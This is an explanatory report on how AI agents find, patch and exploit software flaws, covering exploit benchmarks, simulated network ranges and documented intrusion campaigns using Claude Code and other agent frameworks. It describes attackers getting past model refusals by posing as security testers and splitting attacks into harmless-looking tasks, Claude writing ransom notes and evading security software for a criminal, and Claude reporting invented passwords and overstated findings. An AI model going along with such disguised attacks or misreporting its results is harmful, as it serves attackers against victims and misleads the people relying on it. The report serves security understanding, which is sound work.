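Lbath and colleagues find that patching and patch checking are the least measured of the four tasks they rate, and that the evidence on checking comes mostly from the developers themselves. One reason is that it is hard to tell a correct patch from one that only passes the tests, and another is that many patches stay inside companies. Anthropic reports that customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through its Claude Security product, but gives no failure rate.

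Open-source maintainers provide a stricter test, because they can refuse a patch. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits programme. They accepted every patch submitted by PortGPT, an agent for the Linux kernel, but PortGPT had the easier task of adapting existing fixes to older versions. At curl, a few of the patches from OSS Scanner were almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg described the results.

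## How well do agents turn a flaw into a working attack?

By early 2024, researchers had mostly tested language models' hacking skills on toy websites and training puzzles. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested them on 15 published flaws in real software. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and a few other tools, connected by 91 lines of code. The agent could read a short public description of each flaw, nearly always from its *CVE record*, the entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts each, although a single attempt worked only 40% of the time. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none.

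### What a description is worth to an agent

When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%), and they concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. But GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those. The descriptions therefore probably helped with the attack as well as the search, though 15 flaws are too few to be sure.

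Many public descriptions name the kind of flaw and the affected program but give no instructions for an attack. A chatbot with a limit on detail could give a similarly general explanation, yet GPT-4 worked out the missing steps by trying them. The agent could also search the web and may have found fuller accounts there, so the descriptions may not fully explain its success.

Newer agents still do better when they are told about a flaw than when they have to find it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in a test on 70 vulnerable web applications, agents given accurate information about the flaw succeeded in up to 90% of cases. Agents that had to look for the flaws themselves generally found about half of them.

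### From a crash to control

Most of the flaws in the 2024 study were in web applications, where an attack can be a series of fairly ordinary requests. Browsers and operating systems are harder to attack. The usual proof of a flaw there is a crash, but an attacker has to exploit the same flaw while keeping the program running, and then control what it does next.

The toy server's flaw is not enough by itself to take over the machine. The seven-byte message can leak another user's data but cannot change anything on the server. An attacker would also need a flaw that allows writing to memory, and would need to know where to write. Modern systems hide this location by loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The stray bytes from the toy server might include an address, which would help the attacker use the second flaw.

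Exploit writers call partial gains of this kind *primitives*. A typical exploit chains several together and fails if any step fails. A leak reveals an address, the address lets the attacker make a controlled change to memory, and that change redirects the program to the attacker's instructions. Browsers add sandboxes, so control over one part does not give control over the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws and bad at building such chains. It had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' programs, but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues turned the experiment into a benchmark of 250 attempts, five at each of 50 kinds of crash. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of them and got part of the way in another 29. The target was a stand-in for the process that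 displays a web page, without the browser's sandbox or other outer defences. The two models did not face identical conditions, but no plausible difference in set-up would explain a gap of 181 to 2.

Mythos Preview did not always succeed. It found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

### Where the models stop

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit even when it fails, which a simple count of exploits doesn't show. A program checked each of the 16 achievements mentioned earlier, which the paper groups into five stages. The tests used 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with its normal defences switched on. For each flaw, each model received the patch and a short description, and had three runs of up to 300 steps. The table covers five of the nine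 models and gives the number of flaws on which each one reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| Gains a primitive inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gains a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
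| Runs code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V8's sandbox isolates the memory that holds a web page's data, and nearly all the public models failed to get past it. Many gave up with plenty of steps left, so a lack of steps doesn't fully explain this. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 21 flaws and ran its own code on 18 of them. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, and only when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool.

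*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second set of runs, in which the test program prompted models that seemed stuck or stopped early. Across both sets, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of the 41 flaws. For one flaw, it built an almost perfectly reliable exploit, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

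Running code inside V8 is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab. An attacker who wanted to take over the whole computer would still have to escape from the tab.

### How much the defences help

*ExploitGym* is broader, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent had one two-hour attempt to run code it should not have been able to run and fetch a secret string. A second agent then judged whether the first had used the intended flaw.

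With the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three. The other four models succeeded on none.

In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with an input that crashed only a special debugging version of V8. In the released version, the same input produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out the underlying flaw and found a variation of the input that read past the end of an object. It used this to learn where things were in memory, and eventually made the program run a command. The attack failed once the defences were restored.

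ExploitGym and the V8 test measure different things, which helps explain why Mythos Preview scored 17% in ExploitGym but 44% (18 out of 41) in the V8 test, which looks harder. For the V8 test, Lee and Brumley supplied the patch, allowed three runs and chose flaws for which a working exploit would earn a $10,000 reward from Google. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym came from automatic fuzzing, and some may be impossible to exploit. More time also helped Mythos Preview, which was still gaining successes at the end when the limit rose to six hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour.

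Agents also obtained the secret string by exploiting a different flaw from the one assigned, which complicates the benchmark but would help an attacker. Mythos Preview did this in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually they had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few runs, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones.

Some software can be exploited without a long chain. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money, and an unexpected sequence of valid transactions may be enough to empty it. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts from attacks reported since January 2026. In this test, the agent had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. In simulation, with eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

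### When the repair gives away the flaw

The patch for an N-day shows attackers where to look. With open-source software, they can compare the old code with the new. Closed-source software is harder to read, but they can still compare the compiled program before and after an update. An agent can start from either the patch or the advisory that comes with it, though both are written for defenders.

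Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take a skilled person so long that most users had time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

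To measure how much faster models are, the study used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, the agents saw the changed source code but not Mozilla's test for the patch. For Windows, they had the compiled programs before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public advisory. Each model made three attempts at every stage.

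| Result | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Crash, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Full exploit, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Full exploit, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On Windows, a full exploit meant giving a user with few rights complete control of the machine. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

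Mozilla typically publishes a fix in its source code before shipping it to users, and the median delay for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview who started as soon as the fix for that first exploit appeared would have had a working attack 18 days before the repaired browser came out. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Microsoft's automatic update service, which takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

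The results also cast doubt on how companies decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

These figures measure the speed of only one step, under good conditions. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine outside the browser. The Windows exploits only help somebody who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also told the agents which changes were security patches, while an attacker who watches Mozilla's code has to pick them out from all the ordinary changes. After building an exploit, an attacker still has to find unpatched machines and get the exploit onto them undetected. Even if these steps took a week, the total would be much shorter than the month or more that was usual in 2020.

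The obvious response is to deliver patches faster, since withholding them would leave everyone exposed. Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Faster releases do little for medical devices and factory equipment, which may not be updated until a maintenance window months later.

### Ready-made exploits on 300 servers

Attackers who target old flaws often don't need to build an exploit, because someone has already published one. The best-known collection of published exploits is Metasploit, a free program that penetration testers use. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents Metasploit, two scanning tools and a server's network address. They didn't tell the agents what was running on the server, but they did tell them that the attack was authorised.

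Each of the 300 servers ran one program with a published flaw, alongside one or three programs with no known flaws. An agent succeeded if it gained a command line on the server in at least one of three attempts. On servers with one extra program, the 19 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, had success rates from 12% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 was second at 68%. On servers with three extra programs, the rates ranged from 10.7% to 68.7%, so the added programs distracted the agents very little.

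The 69.3% figure comes from a test on 300 servers that share only 30 flaws, so the test is less broad than it sounds. The agents mostly identified a program, looked it up in Metasploit and ran the matching exploit, which takes much less skill than the chains in ExploitBench. Inadequate tools caused 46% of the failures, for example when Metasploit had no exploit for the flaw. Another 42% happened because the agent used the tools badly. Some agents searched for an exact version number, found nothing, and missed an exploit listed under the program's name alone.

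This reliance on tools is also worrying, because an agent can use them to exploit flaws that its training data didn't cover. Gemini 3 Pro broke into a server through a flaw that became public three months after the model's training data ended. It succeeded because Metasploit contained an exploit and the model recognised the program. Removing every description of an attack from the training data would not have prevented this.

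### Simulated company networks

After breaking into one machine, an intruder usually has to find passwords, move to other machines and gain more access rights before reaching anything valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on these steps in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built by experts.

One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, starting with the intruder already inside. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, which suggests that the two models were nearly equal, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

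Ten attempts are too few to support that conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, also points out that some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. When AISI tested a newer version in May, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

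Both networks were weakly defended, and their designers had laid out a route for the attacker. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got through it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12, with the other stopped by a technical fault unrelated to the test, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

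The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also reports that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start, which makes the speed, and perhaps the success rate, less impressive. The mistake does not change the trend much. Before April no model had completed a range with a planted route, and by December two models could reliably find their own route through a better-protected one.

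### What a prepared target leaves out

Nobody was watching any of these networks or servers. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had no security team either. Many agents in the 300-server test tried one exploit after another on a server, which would be easy to notice at a company that monitors its machines. Some companies also set up decoy machines to attract and expose intruders. An agent could lose its access partway through an attack, and none of the tests measured how well it would recover.

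Real attackers also have fewer chances to retry. An agent in ExploitGym could reset the target after a failed attempt and try again, but in a real attack, a failed exploit may crash the program and alert its owner. This is why attackers value reliable exploits highly.

Apart from Zero Energy, the tests either gave the agent a known flaw or guaranteed that there was one to find. A real network may have no flaw that the agent can reach, or may depend on unusual software that the agent has never seen. There is much less evidence from networks that nobody prepared for a test, although some comes from the agents that turned to outside systems during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

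In other respects, the tests understate what attackers could do. Most allowed only a few hours and a handful of attempts, and ExploitGym supplied no specialised tools. Attackers can also choose their targets. An agent that got into one server in a hundred would be of little use to a security consultant, but a criminal could run it against ten thousand servers and get into about a hundred. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) similarly argues that cheap agents could do damage well before they match an expert.

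The strongest results also come from models with some or all of their safeguards switched off. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards back on, and it produced no exploits. The safeguards stopped the agent before its first tool call in 88.2% of tasks, and in the rest it got no further than examining the target. Trained refusals blocked far fewer tasks. GPT-5.4, running without the safeguards that sit outside the model, declined only 36 of the 898 tasks. But the instructions in this test asked openly for an exploit, and a real attacker can claim to be doing something else.

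## What did AI agents do in the 2025 intrusion campaigns?

In 2025, criminals and spies used AI agents to attack organisations. Two well-documented cases involve Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users' requests to Claude Code pass through Anthropic's service, so the company's investigators could review what the agent had done, but not what the attackers did without it. Neither case is typical. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and singled out these two cases for detailed description.

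### Extortion with a human in charge

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then demanded money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted as it worked. The file claimed that the user was testing networks under official contracts, and it set out preferred methods and targets. Claude Code then did work at every stage of the crime:

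- It scanned thousands of the gateways through which staff connect to company networks from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country.
- During break-ins, it picked out the most important machines and collected passwords.
- When security software caught the criminal's tools, it wrote disguised versions and then a new tool.
- It copied and organised the stolen data, which included patients' records, bank details and documents under US arms-export controls.
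- It studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each.

The demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days. Claude Code also planned other ways to make money from a victim, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors.

Anthropic has described the human's role in this campaign in two ways. In August, it stressed that Claude Code had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions can be true if Claude Code did the work within each stage while the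 criminal decided what to do next. But the November wording also made the company's newer case look like a bigger step by comparison.

The user's claim to be a security tester can't fully explain why Claude Code went along with all this, because security testing doesn't involve sending ransom notes. The model failed to refuse even where the criminal purpose was obvious. Anthropic published a simulated version of one of the agent's session summaries, which lists turning access into money and setting up anonymous channels for extortion among the user's aims. Safeguards designed for chatbots should have had a good chance of stopping the ransom notes, since those are also text.

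### A framework for espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

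The operators had built a framework of ordinary software around Claude Code. It split each attack into small jobs, assigned them to copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. The copies used other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Most of these programs were free tools that penetration testers use every day, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. The group's own code mainly connected them.

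People did the hardest part, which was building the framework. Starting an attack then took very little effort. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that an operator would enter a target and click a button.

### Who did what in the six phases

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Almost nothing | Chose the targets, started the framework and posed as security testers |
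| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at the same time, listed hundreds of services and looked for weak points | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Breaking in | Found vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, and used them once it had approval | Approved the use of the exploits |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems and recorded what each one opened | Reviewed what Claude had collected and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
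| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data, created hidden accounts and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved the final selection of data |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up the attack throughout | Used the records to resume work and hand it over |

The human approvals shown in the table did not control everything Claude did to a target. In one example Anthropic gives of the third phase, Claude found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. It wrote an exploit and tested it by looking for a signal back from the target. A person reviewed the findings and approved an attack only after this test, but the exploit must already have had some effect on the target for the signal to arrive.

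In one example of the fifth phase, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes, created a hidden account for later use, and downloaded and sorted the results. Nobody reviewed its work until after these steps, when a person approved which data to take in the final exfiltration.

Klein told CyberScoop that, at an earlier checkpoint, Claude listed the systems it had found and waited for a human before testing any of them. The worked example of the third phase leaves out that checkpoint, so the example may be simplified.

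The records from the sixth phase let an operator resume an attack days later without reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic also has evidence that the group handed its access over to other teams once it had the information it wanted. Banning the group's accounts therefore stopped it from using Claude, but would not by itself have removed the intruders from any network they had already entered.

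### An attack in innocent-looking pieces

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and by splitting the attack into separate tasks for Claude.

Administrators and penetration testers routinely check which services a machine runs, try passwords and list the tables in a database. These steps become an attack when somebody combines them for a harmful purpose without the owner's consent. The framework held the overall plan, while each copy of Claude received one technical task without the wider context.

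Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath in December 2025 that the group had also spread the pieces over many accounts. He said each piece often looked benign on its own, and the malicious pattern appeared only when somebody put them together. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

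A limit on detail doesn't help when an attack is split into tasks that each seem harmless. Each task could be completely specific because it gave the AI no reason to withhold anything, and a program combined the results. The operators of GTG-1002 had to work out how to split the work only once, when they built the framework, and could then reuse it on about 30 organisations. Their skill still mattered, but they no longer had to apply it to every step.

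Some of the tasks Claude carried out probably revealed the attackers' purpose, although Anthropic writes that every task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". A penetration tester might create a hidden account to show a client that it was possible, but it is much harder to see why a tester would sort the client's private data by its value to an intelligence service.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise a flag immediately. Such a rule would also flag requests from people whose job is to test their own systems.

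### Signs that Claude was acting

Anthropic cites the speed, volume and pattern of Claude's activity as evidence that Claude carried out the attacks rather than advising people who did. At the busiest times, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, too many for a person to read each result and choose the next step.

The first version of Anthropic's online summary put the speed at "thousands of requests per second". The company corrected this a day later, but Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, was still using the wrong figure after the December hearing. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* relies on it for part of its argument about the speed of attacks. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower, though still far beyond what a person could do by hand.

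Speed alone doesn't show that a model was making choices, since a simple script can also send several requests per second. Anthropic therefore also points out that Claude read large amounts of data and wrote comparatively little text, as one would expect if it was searching stolen files. Someone who wants advice usually types a short question and gets a long explanation.

A person who pasted in long documents and asked for short summaries would produce the same imbalance, but could not do so several times per second. A simple script could work that fast, but it could not judge which records were valuable. The two signs are therefore much more convincing together. However, Anthropic has not published the figures behind the imbalance.

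The group's working hours suggest that Claude seldom worked for long without someone nearby. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that it observed lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays. An agent that needed no supervision could have continued through the night. Anthropic uses the schedule as evidence that the operators were in China.

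### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of it, but the company has given several descriptions of what that figure measures. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", and in the online summary it is a share of the whole campaign. In Graham's spoken testimony it is a share of the work that had previously required humans, and in the written version it is a share of tasks. None of these statements includes a count.

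The worked examples make it possible to check what the figure could mean. In the break-in example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time is:

human share = human minutes ÷ (human minutes + AI minutes)

The human's share of the time could be as low as 2 ÷ (2 + 240), or about 1%, and as high as 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14%. Longer runs probably needed longer reviews, which would make the share 3% or 4%. The database example, with two to six hours for Claude and five to 20 minutes for the human, also gives a range of about 1% to 14%.

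Other ways of counting give very different results:

| What one counts | Basis | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in either example | Minutes of review against hours of AI work | 1–14% |
| Steps listed in the break-in example | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Steps listed in the database example | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Workers | One operator managing the equivalent of a ten-person team | 9% |
| Requests and approvals | 4 to 6 approvals against thousands of requests | Under 1% |
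| Critical decisions | 4 to 6 per campaign, all by humans | 100% |

Claude did 87.5% of the listed steps in one count and 82% in the other, both within Anthropic's range. This matches Graham's written explanation that the figure is a share of tasks. But the percentage depends heavily on how someone divides the work into steps. Scanning a company's entire infrastructure counts as one step, and so does "reviews AI findings", which might take a minute or involve checking dozens of passwords.

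The figure of "4 to 6" critical decisions is also ambiguous. Lee took it as the total for the whole operation, but it more likely applies to each target, because Anthropic writes that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target". With about 30 targets, people could then have made well over a hundred such decisions, though an attack that failed early would have needed fewer.

All these counts leave out the work of building the framework. They also don't separate the model's work from that of the ordinary software around it, which handled much of the coordination. It would be more accurate to say that 80 to 90% of the listed work was automated, and that Claude did most of the parts that needed judgement. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used a more cautious description in its headline, "AI-Assisted,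 Partially Autonomous".

For safeguards, the exact percentage matters less than the kind of work left to people, who chose targets, read summaries and gave approval.

### Invented passwords and few break-ins

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

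Some of these errors should have been easy to catch automatically, since a program can test a password by trying to log in. No similar test can show whether a document is secret or valuable, so a person would have to judge that. Anthropic does not give an error rate. The worked examples allow only a few minutes of human review after hours of AI work, so either most checks were quick or the examples describe runs that went unusually well.

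Most of the attacks failed. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises the question of whether the group would have done better with more traditional methods and more human involvement. Answering that requires knowing how often the group succeeds against similar targets without AI. A low rate may also be acceptable to spies if each attempt takes little effort, and Anthropic says the organisations breached included major technology companies and government agencies.

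### Doubts about the report

Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report, and their most common complaint was that it lacked evidence. Companies that report an intrusion usually publish *indicators of compromise*, such as network addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. Anthropic's report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report".

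The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that an attack specialist who uses the name djnn made the same criticism more bluntly, noting that Anthropic had not even named the tools. The Stack contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which did publish indicators for a China-linked group it believed was using language models. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

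Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This would have helped those partners, but the critics were right that everyone else could not check the report or search their own networks for the indicators.

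Beaumont also objected that the attackers had invented nothing and that existing security products could already detect their tools. Anthropic largely agrees. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques and mattered for its speed and scale. Ars Technica compares the advance to older hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which were useful but, in its view, did not make attackers much more capable. But a person using Metasploit has to choose a suitable exploit and interpret the result, while an agent does both, as the test on 300 servers showed.

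Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests that it fulfilled correctly. Claude also gave the operators plenty of nonsense, including passwords that did not exist. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, seemed to read the figure as a success rate. In disbelief, he asked Ars Technica why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when other users have to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense.

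Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but listed what was still unknown, including which tasks AI had truly sped up, how reliable its output was and how often humans had stepped in. Graham's testimony a month later clarified the last point slightly but did not settle the other two.

Others questioned the motives of Anthropic and the hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a supporter of open-weight models, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate such models "out of existence". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American service that was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted publicity. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because it was among the best models available. In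 the same testimony, he credited US chip export limits, which Anthropic supports, for China's lack of an equivalent. Anthropic's interest in the story is a good reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the story false.

There has been little independent confirmation of the GTG-1002 account. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attacks, cites Anthropic's own report as its source. Graham's testimony was under oath, but it also came from Anthropic. The best reason to accept the core of the account is that Anthropic could see the activity on its own service and disclosed embarrassing facts, including that its safeguards had failed and that detection took up to two weeks. The attribution to China and the 80 to 90% figure are harder for outsiders to assess.

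Later cases have made the general picture more plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker the company has investigated. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time, and security experts largely welcomed the report. Microsoft had separately described one method used by a Russia-linked group in the report, so at least part of that case does not depend on Anthropic's word.

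## Has an intrusion run with no human directing it?

The operators of GTG-1002 approved the main steps of their attacks in 2025. A year later, Google reported that some criminals no longer approved even the main steps. But an attack can lack human direction in three ways: nobody approves its steps, nobody chooses the target, or nobody wants an attack at all. A criminal who leaves an agent running overnight approves none of its steps during that time, but still wanted the break-in and probably picked the victim.

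### From a patch to an attack

In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described an AI system it had found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system links several agents and uses both leading models and models that run locally. It repeats four steps:

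1. It compares the code of widely used programs before and after each patch.
2. It infers from the change which flaw the patch removes.
3. It drafts an exploit for machines that don't have the patch yet.
4. It runs the exploit without waiting for anyone's approval.

Xiao and colleagues tested the middle two steps in a laboratory, but they told the models which changes were security patches and gave them no real machines to attack. exploit_agent has to do more than those models did. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

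The server also contained victims' data, most notably from French media, entertainment and education websites. The same server held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells. The stolen data is good evidence that the operators got into real systems, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent got in unaided, because the operators could have used some of these scripts by hand.

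Google describes the operators as Russian-speaking but did not name a group or a state. It bases the description on comments in the code, including an instruction to put the access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file rather than in a chat. Comments are weak evidence of who wrote a program, since people copy code and models write it. The instruction does show that the system had a human user, who at least had to supply the keys.

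exploit_agent is also noisy. Google says that such tools leave recognisable traces and that some of their exploits do not work. Otto gives another example of this sloppiness. After the makers of PHP, a language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Failed attempts cost an attacker little if the next one starts automatically, but they give the victim's security staff something to notice.

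John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, said that most attackers still go after "known, unfixed issues", but faster and at a larger scale. A machine patched before exploit_agent finishes the exploit is therefore still safe from that exploit, though the agent leaves less time to patch.

### Thousands of passwords in six hours

Google had described a less complete form of automation in September. A criminal, probably seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from others. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker assembled the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Text files gave the steps for scanning and for collecting what the scans found.

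After that, the agents fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. The attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials belonging to third parties, according to CyberInsider.

Google considered the techniques old, but its researchers were struck by how fast the agents could combine them and how little human involvement this took. For GTG-1002, building the framework had been the hardest part, and people did it. Here, an attacker with a chatbot and some text files had a working system within an afternoon. This case doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because the attacker had already broken into a company's cloud systems and knew what to write in the playbooks.

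### Frameworks anyone can download

Other attackers use agent frameworks made for penetration testers instead of building their own. The best known is ARTEX, from China. A Chinese-speaking attacker used it against South Korean banks, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, in a campaign that exposed customers' personal and credit card data. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) relays findings by the security company CrowdStrike, which found the attacker's files in folders open to anyone on the internet.

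The files included session histories from Claude Code, but at least some of those sessions apparently ran on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. ARTEX itself mainly used a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller. The name of a tool therefore doesn't reliably show which developer's safeguards an attacker faced. A developer can train its own model to refuse attacks, but that training doesn't affect another company's model running in the same tool.

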